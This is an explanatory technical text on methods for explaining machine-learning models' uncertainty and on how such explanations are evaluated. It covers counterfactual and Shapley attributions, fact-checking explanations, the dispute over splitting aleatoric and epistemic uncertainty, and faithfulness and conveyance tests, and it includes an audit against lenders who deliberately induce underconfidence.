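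No explanation can guarantee more confidence than the model has in the case itself, which limits how much the method can explain about uncertainty. For the flower with 51% confidence, it can identify values that keep the confidence from falling below 51%, but not what keeps it from rising. For the blurred mole, an upper limit on confidence would identify the blur as the source of the uncertainty, because blur alone is enough to hold the classifier at 50%, whether or not there is a mark. Chagas and colleagues define only a lower limit, so their method explains why a model is confident better than why it is unsure.

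The guarantee also concerns only the model's own score, which may be poorly calibrated.

### Describing conflicts in the evidence

Scores for features suit tables and photographs, but they are awkward for a fact-checker comparing news reports. Sun, Warren and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking*, argue that a statement such as "I am 73% confident" doesn't show users which pieces of evidence conflict, so users can't resolve the disagreement. Their method, fact-checking CLUE, produces a written explanation of a language model's uncertainty about a claim. It shares only its acronym with counterfactual CLUE.

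Suppose the claim is that green tea lowers blood pressure. One article reports a trial in which blood pressure fell, and another reports a trial in which it stayed the same. The method works as follows:

1. It computes the entropy of the model's probabilities for three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is neutral. Probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15% give 1.46 bits, close to the maximum of 1.58 for three answers.
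2. It finds related passages in the claim and the articles. A language model contains many attention heads, components that determine how strongly each word influences the processing of the others. The method takes the head in the final layer that matters most for the verdict and groups the words that it links most strongly into pairs of passages, such as "lowers blood pressure" and "stayed the same".
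3. A second language model labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The original model gives its verdict and then writes an explanation based on the three most important pairs.

The last step has two versions. In one, the model is given the three pairs and asked how they affect its confidence. The other uses the same instructions but also steers the explanation towards the chosen passages. While the model writes, the weight on all words outside those passages is multiplied by 0.01 in 100 selected attention heads. Both versions need access to the model's internal computations, so a user can't apply them to a model available only through a company's website.

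If a fact-checker reads that the model is unsure because the two trials reached different results, she can look up which trial was larger or whether the participants drank the same amount of tea. This makes the explanation much more useful to her than an uncertainty score of 1.46 bits.

But the explanation is less closely tied to the entropy than in the other methods. A Shapley value is a share of a calculated difference in entropy, whereas fact-checking CLUE selects passages for their importance to the verdict, and a passage can matter to the verdict without making the model unsure. The model then writes its own account of how the passages affected its confidence, and the procedure does not ensure that this account is correct. Sun and colleagues also restrict the method to uncertainty that comes from conflicting evidence. If the model is unsure because the articles contain too little information,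 or because they contradict what it learned in training, the explanation will not identify the source of the uncertainty.

### From explanation to action

These methods produce different kinds of output, and each suits a different response.

| Method | What the user sees | What the user could do |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual CLUE | A similar input about which the model is surer, such as the same mole without blur | Retake the photograph |
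| Shapley attribution of entropy | Each feature's share of the departure from a baseline | Correct a faulty input or obtain a missing value |
| Covariance of attributions | The features and pairs of features that divide the ensemble | Collect training data with those features and retrain |
| Attribution of a variance output | The features that go with scattered outcomes | Take a more informative measurement or allow a wider margin of error |
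| Logic-based explanation | Feature values that guarantee a minimum confidence | Double-check those values before relying on the answer |
| Fact-checking CLUE | A description of passages that agree or conflict | Compare the sources |

The right response also depends on the kind of uncertainty. According to *Sensitivity Analysis for Predictive Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, a feature that strongly affects aleatoric uncertainty probably interacts with something the data doesn't record, which suggests finding and measuring that missing factor. If a feature strongly affects epistemic uncertainty, operators should monitor it and keep its values within the range where the model is confident. Keeping values in range is possible only for features that operators can control, such as a machine's temperature, and not for a patient's age.

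Wang and colleagues describe an explanation that led to a practical suggestion. A lung cancer screening model gave a false positive for a 71-year-old man who smoked and drank but had a good diet. Its uncertainty was 0.916, of which their method attributed 0.48 to the feature "Smoker". An oncologist who saw this said that a yes-or-no answer was not enough and that "we must know how much he smokes".

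The method had not detected that the answer was too coarse. It compresses a patient's record, tries to reconstruct it, and treats the errors as a sign of uncertainty, giving more weight to features that matter more for the prediction. The 0.48 meant that "Smoker" was an important feature and was poorly reconstructed. The oncologist inferred that the answer was too coarse from their own knowledge of the disease. Another reader could have concluded that the training data contained too few smokers like this man, and asked for data on more patients instead of more detail about this one.

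## What post-hoc explanations of uncertainty cannot show

The score of 0.48 for "Smoker" is consistent with both readings because an uncertainty attribution divides an estimate the model has already computed among the features it received. The attribution doesn't show whether that estimate is right, and it can't assign any of the uncertainty to features the model didn't receive.

### Confident mistakes leave little to explain

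In the earlier example, softmax gave a photograph of an apple a 98.7% probability of being one of three bird species. The entropy of that prediction is 0.12 bits, out of a possible 1.58. A clear photograph of a bird with the same probabilities has the same entropy. In either case, a method that assigns all the entropy to pixels has only 0.12 bits to distribute, and the user gets no warning that the apple is unfamiliar.

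The same problem occurs with real data. Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, trained 17 methods on measurements of white wines and checked whether their epistemic uncertainty was higher for unseen red wines. Most did well at first, because red wines as a group have quite different measurements. They then compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. The red wines still combined their measurements in unfamiliar ways, and a program trained to recognise them ranked a random red above a random white 95% of the time. The best of the 17 methods, an ensemble, gave the red wine the higher uncertainty only 67% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The two methods that had estimated epistemic uncertainty most accurately in the main tests managed 53% and 55%, so an attribution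 for either would have almost no extra uncertainty about the red wines to explain.

One cause is that the network can convert an unfamiliar input into the same internal features as a familiar one, so later steps can't distinguish them. *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (2026) adds that the estimate of epistemic uncertainty can vanish as networks get larger.

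A model's estimated epistemic uncertainty can fall almost to zero while its predictions remain uncertain. In an experiment in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, a hidden fact determines whether the probability of a positive answer is 90% or 10%, and the available data contain no clue to it, so the best prediction is 50%. As eight networks learned to predict 50%, their disagreement disappeared, and the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell from 0.33 to 0.0005 bits. The true value stayed at 0.53 bits. An explanation of the estimated epistemic uncertainty would therefore have almost nothing to explain, even though more than half of the total uncertainty came from not knowing the hidden fact.

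A developer could reply that the explanation describes the model correctly and the fault is in the estimate. Better estimates do help. Wizgall and colleagues tried a constraint on the weights that helps a network keep different inputs apart. It raised the correlation between estimated and true epistemic uncertainty by about 0.1 in four methods that rely on a single network's features, but made no difference to ensembles. A separate check for unfamiliar inputs might also detect the apple. But the methods that were best at detecting one kind of unfamiliar wine were poor at detecting another, so low reported uncertainty is weak evidence that an input resembles the model's training data.

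### Causes that are missing from the input

An attribution method can score blur because it is visible in the photograph, but sometimes the uncertainty comes from something the model never receives.

Suppose that a dark mole is malignant 90% of the time if it has changed over the past year and 10% of the time if it hasn't, that half of all dark moles have changed, and that pale moles are never malignant. A classifier given a single photograph can't detect whether the mole has changed.

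| Mole | Malignant if it has changed | Malignant if it has not | Classifier's probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1 bit |
| Pale | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits |

An attribution that compares a dark mole with a pale one assigns the whole bit of uncertainty to the colour. That correctly explains why the classifier is less sure about the dark mole than about the pale one. But asking the patient whether the mole had changed would reduce the uncertainty to 0.469 bits, that of a 90/10 split. The missing history accounts for the other 0.531 bits, yet the attribution gives it no score.

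At a clinic that sees only dark moles, the classifier would give every photograph 50%. The baseline entropy would then also be 1 bit, so every feature would have a Shapley value of zero, even though the classifier would be as uncertain as possible.

These results follow from how the methods work. Perez and colleagues designed theirs to divide nearly all of the entropy among the image's pixels, so it assigns none to anything outside the image. Bley and colleagues show that in an ensemble of simple linear models, a feature can add to the uncertainty only if it is present in the case and the models disagree about its effect.

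The score for colour can still show a developer where to look for an unrecorded factor. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, although people sometimes call it irreducible. According to *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), a richer model can likewise reveal a pattern in apparent noise, except where physical law makes the outcome random, as in radioactive decay.

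Designers can also prepare for missing information they foresee. Suppose half of the patients with dark moles can say whether the mole has changed, and the classifier has an extra input recording whether this history is available. The average entropy for dark moles is then 0.734 bits, and a missing history raises it to 1 bit. "History missing" would get a Shapley value of +0.27 bits, the same as blur in the earlier example. The dermatologist would then know to ask whether the mole has changed, but only because the designers had anticipated that this history might be missing.

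### The dispute over splitting uncertainty

Developers divide uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts to decide whether to improve the input or the training data. Researchers have questioned in several papers whether the usual entropy formula, which counts an ensemble's disagreement as epistemic and the rest as aleatoric, measures what those names suggest.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list properties that uncertainty measures should have and show that the formula violates some of them. One property is that epistemic uncertainty should be highest under complete ignorance, which statisticians often represent by treating every probability from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The table compares a very large ensemble whose members' probabilities are spread evenly over that range with one in which half the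 members give 100% to one answer and half give 100% to the other.

| Members' probabilities of "malignant" | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly from 0% to 100% | 1 bit | 0.72 bits | 0.28 bits |
| Half at 0%, half at 100% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The second ensemble contains more knowledge, because its members at least agree that the case is clear-cut, yet it has the higher epistemic score. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that the formula measures conflict more than ignorance.

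Their experiments support the concern. They trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the available pictures. The noise in the pictures was the same throughout, so they expected the aleatoric estimate to rise towards its true value as the data increased. In three of four cases it started high and fell instead, which suggests that the estimate included some epistemic uncertainty. When they shrank the pictures to 3 × 3 pixels, the epistemic estimate mostly stayed very low even though accuracy collapsed.

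Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, reply that the violated properties reflect choices about how to score predictions. Wimmer and colleagues also wanted the epistemic score to stay the same if every member's probability shifted by the same amount. Entropy violates this property because it comes from a logarithmic score, which gives more weight to differences near 0% and 100%. A squared-error score satisfies it. The violation is also smaller than it first appeared. Wimmer and colleagues report that a shift from 30–70% to 45–85% doubles the score from 0.04 to 0.08 bits, but Alamri and colleagues' figures for the same shift come to 0.039 and 0.043 bits.

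Alamri and colleagues partly agree with the critics on the practical question. They hold that uncertainty is reducible only by a particular resource, such as more data, more computation or a larger model. In one of their experiments, networks with only one or two internal units remained too uncertain even with 20,000 training examples. Since more data didn't help, the usual interpretation would be that noise caused the excess uncertainty, yet using a larger network removed the excess. They also describe how Sale and colleagues defend the division between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Sale and colleagues accept that the same uncertainty can be aleatoric in one setup and epistemic in another, but argue that the terms are sound once researchers state what the setup allows to change.

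Wizgall and colleagues tested the estimates more directly, combining measurements from 13 real datasets with artificial outcomes generated by known processes so that they could calculate the true uncertainties. Across the 17 methods, the correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty, but only from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. One method's two estimates ranked cases almost identically, so explaining its "aleatoric" and "epistemic" parts separately would add little. The tests covered regression but not classification.

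*Position* (2026) cites three studies in which aleatoric scores detected unfamiliar inputs better than epistemic scores did, the opposite of what most researchers would expect. These results are weaker evidence against the division between the two than they seem, because the wine experiment shows that detection success depends heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the researchers choose.

A different training method may make the two parts more distinct. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) uses a separate section of the network for each part, training the epistemic section to predict the model's error and the aleatoric section to predict persistent ambiguity in the labels. This substantially reduced the correlation between the two estimates on five benchmarks. The aleatoric estimates followed disagreement among the people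 who labelled the data, while the epistemic estimates were more sensitive to errors and to the amount of data. The approach needs training data that record label ambiguity, such as several experts' labels for each mole.

An attribution of one part of the uncertainty has all of these problems too. If the epistemic score for a mole comes mostly from its border, the dermatologist learns that the ensemble's members disagree about the border, but not that more pictures of such borders would help. That is a hypothesis, which a developer can test by retraining, as Bley and colleagues did when they restored the missing pictures of people with glasses. As *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* points out, a single epistemic score also can't show whether a developer needs more of the same data or data from a different source.

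### When variation among explanations explains uncertainty

Bley and colleagues' covariance method explains an ensemble's uncertainty by measuring how much its members' attributions vary. But such variation is also the usual sign that an explanation is unreliable. Schiller and colleagues point out that an explanation's uncertainty can explain the model's uncertainty only if the attribution method meets two conditions.

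The method must be conserving, which means that the scores it gives a network's features add up to that network's prediction. If *e*ᵢ is the score of feature *i*, it follows that

variance of the predictions = Σᵢ Σⱼ covariance(*e*ᵢ, *e*ⱼ),

where the sums run over all pairs of features, including each feature paired with itself. The method must also be linear, so that the attribution of a weighted sum of outputs is the same weighted sum of their attributions. Bley and colleagues rely on this when they rewrite the variance as a weighted sum of products of predictions and explain each product separately. Schiller and colleagues count integrated gradients, which adds up a model's slopes along a path from a baseline to the input, among the methods that meet both conditions.

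LIME and the common versions of SHAP, a family of methods based on Shapley values, fail because they rely on random samples. Suppose two identical networks each estimate a lesion's thickness at 3 millimetres, of which 2 come from the border and 1 from the colour. A sampling method only approximates these scores:

| | Border | Colour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Network 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
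| Variance | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The covariance between the two features is −0.25 and counts twice, so the complete sum is 0.25 + 0.25 − 0.50 = 0, which is correct. But Schiller and colleagues show the user only the scores for single features, as do Bley and colleagues in their more successful summary. Here both of those scores are 0.25 and consist entirely of sampling noise. LIME has the further problem that its scores need not add up to the prediction.

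Bley and colleagues state that their method does not specifically restrict the choice of attribution technique, but the example supports Schiller and colleagues' stricter view. A developer who has to use a sampling method could reduce the problem by using the same random samples for every network, so that identical networks get identical scores.

An explanation can still be unreliable after the randomness is removed. Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024), in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, distinguish sampling error from uncertainty caused by the shape of the model's decision boundary, which divides the inputs that get one answer from those that get another. They describe two patients with similar cholesterol and sodium intake who receive the same prediction. Because the boundary near them is jagged, cholesterol is the most important feature for one patient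 and sodium for the other. This can happen with a single network and an exact attribution method, so the covariance method would miss this uncertainty in the explanation.

Explanations also depend on which model a developer happens to train. Marx, Park and colleagues (2023) show in *But Are You Sure?* that two models with nearly optimal performance can have very different explanations. In one simulation, the outcome depended on only the first of three features, but the first two were highly correlated. They fitted a linear model to each of 100 random subsets of the data, and the models consistently underestimated the first feature's importance. Someone who judged uncertainty from the spread of the 100 explanations would have missed the true value.

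Marx and colleagues propose reporting a set of explanations instead of a single one. In one version, they take every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one and report the range of explanations those models give. Under certain assumptions, including that one of the candidate models is correct, the range contains the correct model's explanation with a chosen probability, such as 95%. This guarantee tends to make the ranges wide. Their definition of an explanation is broad enough that a developer could in principle apply the method to uncertainty attributions and report, for example, that blur adds between 0.1 and 0.4 bits of uncertainty instead of exactly 0.27.

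The dermatologist needs such a range if she wants to know what makes moles of this kind hard to diagnose, because an explanation that changes from one good classifier to the next can't show her that. If she only wants to know why this classifier is unsure, other classifiers are irrelevant.

### Uncertainty created on purpose

A lender might want its model to report low confidence for certain applicants. Refusing them because of where they live may be illegal, but the lender can appear cautious by saying the model is "not confident enough". Researchers have shown that a developer can induce this uncertainty by rewarding low confidence for a chosen group during training while keeping the most probable answer the same. Accuracy hardly changes, so an ordinary accuracy test won't reveal the manipulation.

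Suppose an unmanipulated model would predict "will repay" with 95% confidence for each of 100 applicants from one district, and 95 of them would repay. The manipulated model makes the same prediction with 60% confidence. It is still right about 95 of the 100, but the entropy of each prediction has risen from 0.286 to 0.971 bits. If the lender refuses every applicant whose prediction has less than 80% confidence, the manipulation causes it to refuse all 100.

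A faithful uncertainty attribution would probably give a high score to the district or to features that stand in for it. That might make a regulator suspicious, but a model trained in good faith on very few borrowers from the district could produce the same scores. The attribution can't show whether the uncertainty came from the data or the developer introduced it on purpose.

The proposed audit compares confidence with accuracy on independent cases that include the affected group. If the model is right in 95% of that group's cases where it reports 60% confidence, it is badly underconfident for that group. The audit also uses a cryptographic proof that the inspected model is the one in use, so the lender cannot submit a different one. The proof lets the lender keep the model secret.

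The audit works only if the auditor has enough cases from the affected group. These cases are hard to find in lending, because nobody learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Underconfidence can also have innocent causes, so a lender that failed the audit would owe an explanation, but the failure would not prove intent.

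## How explanations of uncertainty are evaluated

An auditor can check a lender's confidence scores because many borrowers eventually repay or default. The reasons for a confidence score are harder to check. If a classifier's low confidence about a mole is attributed to a blurry image, a biopsy will show whether the mole was malignant, but not whether blur lowered the confidence.

### Why there is usually no correct answer

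Training data record the right label for each case, such as "malignant", but not what should make a model unsure. Even a developer with full access to the model can't simply look this up, because a feature's share of the uncertainty depends on the comparison used to calculate it. For the invented classifier that responds to marks and blur, the correct share for blur was 0.06, 0.27 or 0.53 bits, depending on the comparison.

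Expert opinion is a poor guide to whether an explanation of uncertainty is faithful to the model. A dermatologist can point to the part of a photograph that she finds ambiguous, but the classifier's uncertainty may have a different cause. A faithful explanation would then look wrong to her.

Researchers test for properties that a good explanation should have, but it is easy to choose the wrong property. According to Schiller and colleagues, Brown and Talbert expected features responsible for uncertainty to count against the prediction. Schiller and colleagues respond with the example of a model that estimates house prices. If a house is far larger than any in the training data, its size can be the main reason for both the estimate and the uncertainty.

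They also found that researchers had tested their methods in such different ways that nobody could compare the results. To address this, they adapted four of the twelve properties that Nauta and colleagues had listed for explanations of predictions, and added a fifth, conveyance.

| Property | What a good explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Name features whose removal lowers the uncertainty |
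| Repeatability | Stay the same when someone repeats the procedure on the same case |
| Stability | Change little when the case changes little |
| Compactness | Single out a few features |
| Conveyance | Give a higher score to a feature after someone makes it a source of uncertainty |

Schiller and colleagues applied the tests to two datasets. In Wine Quality, a network predicts a wine's rating from 11 measurements. In MNIST, a network identifies handwritten digits. They divided each dataset into five parts, held out each part in turn for testing, and explained 100 randomly chosen cases from it. They measured uncertainty by running each network repeatedly with either dropout sampling or dropconnect, which switches off random connections instead of whole units.

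All the explanations came from the covariance method of Bley and colleagues, which scores a feature by how much its attribution varies across the repeated predictions. For the wines, the attributions came from five techniques. Three (integrated gradients, input × gradient and layer-wise relevance propagation) calculate attributions from the network's internals without adding randomness. The other two, SHAP and LIME, rely on random samples and so don't meet the covariance method's conditions. A good test should therefore give SHAP and LIME worse scores, so the experiment checks the tests as well as the explanations.

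### Removing the features that an explanation blames

The most common test of faithfulness is feature flipping, a deletion test applied to uncertainty: removing the features that an explanation blames should make the model surer. The test has three steps:

1. Compute the model's uncertainty about a case and rank the features by their uncertainty attribution.
2. Replace the top-ranked feature with a neutral value and compute the uncertainty again.
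3. Continue down the ranking, then calculate the area under the curve of uncertainty against the number of features removed.

In its simplest form, the score for a case with *n* features is an average,

score = (1/*n*) Σ *u*(*x*₍ₖ₎),

where *x*₍ₖ₎ is the case after the removal of its *k* top-ranked features, *u* is the model's uncertainty, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *n*. A lower score is better because it means that the uncertainty fell early.

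The hypothetical classifier's prediction for the blurred photograph of a marked mole has an entropy of 1 bit. One explanation ranks the blur first, and the other ranks the mark first.

| Features removed | Entropy if blur ranks first | Entropy if mark ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 bits | 1.000 bits |
| The top-ranked one | 0.469 bits | 1.000 bits |
| Both | 0.469 bits | 0.469 bits |
| **Score** | **0.469** | **0.734** |

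The test correctly selects the explanation that attributes the uncertainty to blur. But the example assumes that blur can be removed cleanly, and in practice, removing a feature means replacing it with something else. For the wines, Schiller and colleagues drew plausible replacement values from the training data. For the digits, they blurred the pixels. Blurring would be a very poor choice for the invented classifier, because blur is what makes it uncertain. More generally, a replacement can produce an input unlike anything in the training data, which may raise the model's uncertainty even if the explanation was right.

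Schiller and colleagues' results show that the test can be weak. On the wine data, SHAP and LIME scored only 5% to 9% worse than the other three techniques, although SHAP's rankings were practically random. The test was erratic on the digit data. Schiller and colleagues checked whether different explanation methods got their best and worst scores on the same cases, and the average correlation was 0.82 for the wine data but only 0.04 for the digit data. They conclude that the field needs new tests of faithfulness designed for uncertainty.

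Bley and colleagues report that, in their own benchmarks, the covariance method was substantially more faithful than an ordinary explanation technique applied directly to the uncertainty. Those benchmarks used feature flipping, so the size of the advantage may depend on how the researchers replaced the features.

Retraining the model after each removal can avoid unfamiliar inputs, because the model learns to predict without the missing features. Wang and colleagues did this with the method that attributed 0.48 of a cancer model's uncertainty to "Smoker". They removed the features that the explanations ranked as most uncertain, retrained the model and measured how well it still separated patients with and without colorectal cancer. The model generally did better when features were removed using their method than when they were removed using a simpler version. They take this as evidence that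 their explanations are closer to the true uncertainties.

But the retrained model is a different model, so its performance can't show why the original was uncertain about a particular patient. The test also rewards explanations that name useless features. A column of random numbers would be an ideal feature to name because removing it doesn't reduce performance. This holds even if the original model didn't use the column and it caused none of the uncertainty.

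Even without these problems, there is more than one way to measure faithfulness. *Infidelity*, for example, uses the attribution scores to predict how much the model's output will change when the input changes, then compares the prediction with the actual change. Doubling every score in an explanation would change its infidelity but not its feature-flipping result, which depends only on how the scores are ranked. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) traces such differences to three choices: which inputs to compare, how to assess each comparison and how to combine the results. It also shows that three measures can each rank the same explanations differently. A claim that one method is "more faithful" than another is therefore incomplete without the measure used.

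### Repeatability, stability and compactness

An explanation that changes every time someone runs the program can't be much use to a dermatologist. To measure repeatability, Schiller and colleagues computed each explanation several times with different random seeds and averaged its similarity to the repeats:

repeatability = (1/*M*) Σ similarity(*u*, *u*ₘ),

where *u* is the original list of scores, *u*ₘ is the list from repeat *m*, and *M* is the number of repeats. They measured similarity in two ways. Rank correlation compares the order of the features. Cosine similarity treats each list as an arrow and compares the arrows' directions. Both equal 1 for identical lists.

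The stability test started with 50 slightly altered copies of each case and kept those with nearly the same uncertainty as the original. The score was the largest ratio of the relative change in the explanation to the relative change in the input, so a lower score is better.

Compactness is the entropy of the explanation itself. If *pᵢ* is feature *i*'s share of the total attribution, then

complexity = −Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*.

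This is zero when one feature gets all the attribution. With 11 features, it reaches its maximum of 2.40 when all get equal attribution. The table gives the results for the wines with dropout sampling.

| Attribution technique | Rank repeatability | Cosine repeatability | Instability | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.961 | 0.976 | 24.1 | 1.72 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.967 | 0.979 | 25.9 | 1.70 |
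| Input × gradient | 0.966 | 0.979 | 26.2 | 1.70 |
| SHAP | 0.005 | 0.964 | 4.5 | 2.38 |
| LIME | 0.128 | 0.947 | 510.4 | 2.36 |

SHAP's rankings had almost nothing in common from one run to the next, so a user who reads only the top of the list would get a different answer each time. Yet its cosine similarity was nearly as high as that of the best techniques. The two scores probably differ because SHAP spread the uncertainty almost evenly over all 11 measurements, with a complexity of 2.38 out of a possible 2.40. For example, if three features score 1.00, 1.02 and 0.98 in one run and 1.02, 0.98 and 1.00 in the next, the cosine similarity is 0.9996 but the rank correlation is −0.5.

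One would expect this if most of SHAP's scores came from sampling noise, which affects every feature to a similar degree. Testing only cosine similarity would not have revealed it.

SHAP also had the best stability score, which is a serious problem for that test. SHAP probably scored well because the test measures relative change. A trivial increase can double a feature's score if it is close to zero, and SHAP gave hardly any features such low scores. Schiller and colleagues also found that a few extreme cases dominated the averages, and they advise against using the mean for this measure.

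On the digits, every combination had a rank repeatability of 1.000 and an instability close to zero. Schiller and colleagues leave open whether the explanations were excellent or the tests can't detect differences in images with so many pixels.

Repeatability, stability and compactness don't measure whether an explanation is correct. An explanation that always attributed the classifier's uncertainty about the blurred mole to the mark would score perfectly on all three and still be wrong. A low repeatability score is still informative, because two contradictory rankings of the same features can't both be right.

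### Conveyance: whether new uncertainty appears in the right place

Another approach is to create some uncertainty and see whether the explanation finds it. Schiller and colleagues took each wine, changed one measurement to an extreme value, four standard deviations above the average, and checked whether that measurement rose in the uncertainty ranking. Their score is the relative rank improvement (RRI):

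RRI = (rank before − rank after) ÷ rank before.

Suppose acidity ranks eighth among the 11 sources of uncertainty, and an extreme value lifts it to second. The score is (8 − 2) ÷ 8 = 0.75. If it falls from second to eighth instead, the score is (2 − 8) ÷ 2 = −3. A fall therefore counts for much more than an equal rise, which makes averages hard to interpret without some reference points. The formula gives the following averages when each of the 11 measurements takes a turn at being altered:

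| Rank of the altered measurement | Average RRI |
|---|---|
| Always first | 0.73 |
| Unchanged | 0 |
| Random | −0.65 |
| Always last | −2.02 |

The three techniques without random sampling scored between 0.70 and 0.72, so they must have ranked the altered measurement at or near the top almost every time. SHAP scored −0.50, roughly what random rankings would produce. LIME scored −2.01, which is possible only if it ranked the altered measurement last in nearly every case. Noise alone would not produce such consistent rankings, so LIME probably handles extreme values in a way that systematically prevents the covariance method from detecting them.

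In the test on digits, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours in 25 random patches of each image, turning black pixels white and white pixels black. All eight combinations of techniques had negative average scores, from −0.14 to −0.44, so by this measure the altered patches fell in rank when they should have risen. This may reflect the test more than the explanations. If one patch rises from tenth place to first and another falls from first to third, their scores are 0.9 and −2, and the average is −0.55, even though one patch rose nine places and the other fell only two. Scores also varied so much between images that the test could not rank the methods consistently. Schiller and colleagues suspect that inverting patches may be a poor way to create uncertainty.

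They propose a second measure of conveyance, uncertainty conveyance similarity, which doesn't alter the input. Because the probability of dropout is known, they can calculate approximately how much dropout should make each feature's attribution vary. The measure compares this expected variation with the variation in the actual explanations. On the wine data with dropconnect, the rank correlation between the two was about 0.98 for the three techniques without random sampling, 0.12 for LIME and close to zero for SHAP. A high score shows that an explanation reflects the randomness of dropout, but not that dropout measures the model's uncertainty well.

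The two measures of conveyance barely correlated. For the wines, the correlations across cases lay between −0.11 and 0.09 for every combination of techniques. Schiller and colleagues interpret this to mean that the measures provide complementary information. The same three techniques scored best on both measures for the wines, so the measures differed in which cases they rated highly. The low correlations may be partly an artefact, because almost all the scores were close to the maximum and so varied little. Still, a developer can't rely on either measure alone to judge the explanation of a particular case.

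### Planting a known source of noise

Researchers can't be sure that an extreme measurement makes a model less certain, though it should. They can avoid this doubt by building the data themselves, so that they know which features cause the uncertainty. Iversen and colleagues, who explain uncertainty by attributing a network's variance output to its input features, generated 41,500 artificial cases with 75 features. Seventy features determined the average outcome, and the other five determined how widely outcomes scattered around it. A correct explanation of the uncertainty should therefore identify those five. Iversen and colleagues also added five such features, with matching noise in the outcomes, to real datasets, including one of 1,599 red wines.

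They scored each explanation by how many of the five planted features were among its top five. The last row of the table gives the expected score for a random ranking, which is 5 out of 75 for the artificial data and 5 out of 16 for the wines.

| Method | Artificial data, simple noise | Artificial data, complex noise | Red wines, simple noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance output with SHAP | 85% | 70% | 85% |
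| Variance output with layer-wise relevance propagation | 75% | 41% | 62% |
| Variance output with integrated gradients | 75% | 38% | 61% |
| Shapley method based on Watson and colleagues | 59% | 49% | 41% |
| Counterfactual CLUE | 7% | 7% | 38% |
| Random ranking | 7% | 7% | 31% |

On the artificial data, counterfactual CLUE did no better than chance. This is partly because the averages cover all test cases, including many about which the network was confident, whereas counterfactual CLUE is meant for uncertain ones. When Iversen and colleagues pooled its scores over the 200 most uncertain cases, the overall ranking recovered 85% of the planted features, compared with 5% for 200 random cases. The Shapley method was at a disadvantage because it explained a different type of model.

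SHAP ranked first in the experiments by Iversen and colleagues but near the bottom in those by Schiller and colleagues. These results are compatible because only the covariance method counts SHAP's sampling noise as uncertainty, whereas Iversen and colleagues applied SHAP once, to a single output of the network. An attribution technique can therefore work well for one way of explaining uncertainty and poorly for another.

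The pictures in which a white digit sets the average and a grey digit sets the scatter allow a similar test, since attribution for uncertainty should fall on the grey digit. Layer-wise relevance propagation put 94% of the attribution there, while counterfactual CLUE put 43% there and 27% on the white digit.

Planted noise can also reveal differences that other tests miss. Iversen and colleagues tested faithfulness separately by disturbing the three top-ranked features and checking whether the network's uncertainty then predicted its errors less well. On the original red wine data, without planted features, the effect was close to zero for every method. With planted features, the best method found 85% of them and the worst 38%. The wine dataset is small, and a faithfulness test can detect little when the network has learned little about its own uncertainty.

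One limitation of planted noise is that the test checks the model and the explanation together. If the network never learned that a planted feature makes outcomes noisy, a faithful explanation would leave that feature out and fail the test. Iversen and colleagues guarded against this by first confirming that their networks were well calibrated and that the predicted uncertainty tracked the errors. Their noise is also simpler than most real noise, because no feature in the artificial data affected both the average and the scatter. A mole's border could easily affect both. The tests also cover only aleatoric uncertainty. To plant epistemic uncertainty, a developer would have to withhold some training data, as Bley and colleagues did with pictures of people wearing glasses.

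### Testing written explanations

Fact-checking CLUE produces sentences instead of scores, so it can't be tested by flipping a ranking. Sun and colleagues therefore adapted an existing method, the correlational counterfactual test, to create Entropy-CCT. It is based on the idea that a faithful explanation should be more likely to mention words that change the model's uncertainty a lot.

1. Insert a random adjective before a noun, or a random adverb before a verb, in the claim or the evidence. "Green tea lowers blood pressure" might become "Green tea rapidly lowers blood pressure".
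2. Measure how much the entropy of the model's verdict changes, ignoring the direction of the change.
3. Have the model explain its uncertainty about the altered text, and record whether the explanation mentions the inserted word.
4. Repeat this for 12 insertions in each of 600 cases, then compute the correlation between the change in entropy and the mentions.

The correlation is

*r* = (*A* − *B*) ÷ *S* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)),

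where *A* is the average change in entropy for words that the explanation mentions, *B* is the average for words that it doesn't, *S* is the standard deviation of all the changes, and *p* is the share of words mentioned. Suppose explanations mention half of the words, *A* is 0.12 bits, *B* is 0.10 bits and *S* is 0.10 bits. Then *r* is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Sun and colleagues tested three language models on each of two fact-checking datasets. They compared plain prompting with fact-checking CLUE, which they ran both with and without steering. Plain prompting asks the model to find the passages that affected its uncertainty and explain their effect, while fact-checking CLUE supplies the passages.

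| Model and dataset | Plain prompting | Passages supplied | Passages supplied, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HealthVer | −0.028 | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| OLMo, HealthVer | −0.100 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Gemma, HealthVer | −0.105 | 0.007 | 0.021 |
| Qwen, DRUID | −0.080 | 0.089 | 0.102 |
| OLMo, DRUID | −0.130 | 0.014 | 0.099 |
| Gemma, DRUID | −0.120 | 0.043 | 0.098 |

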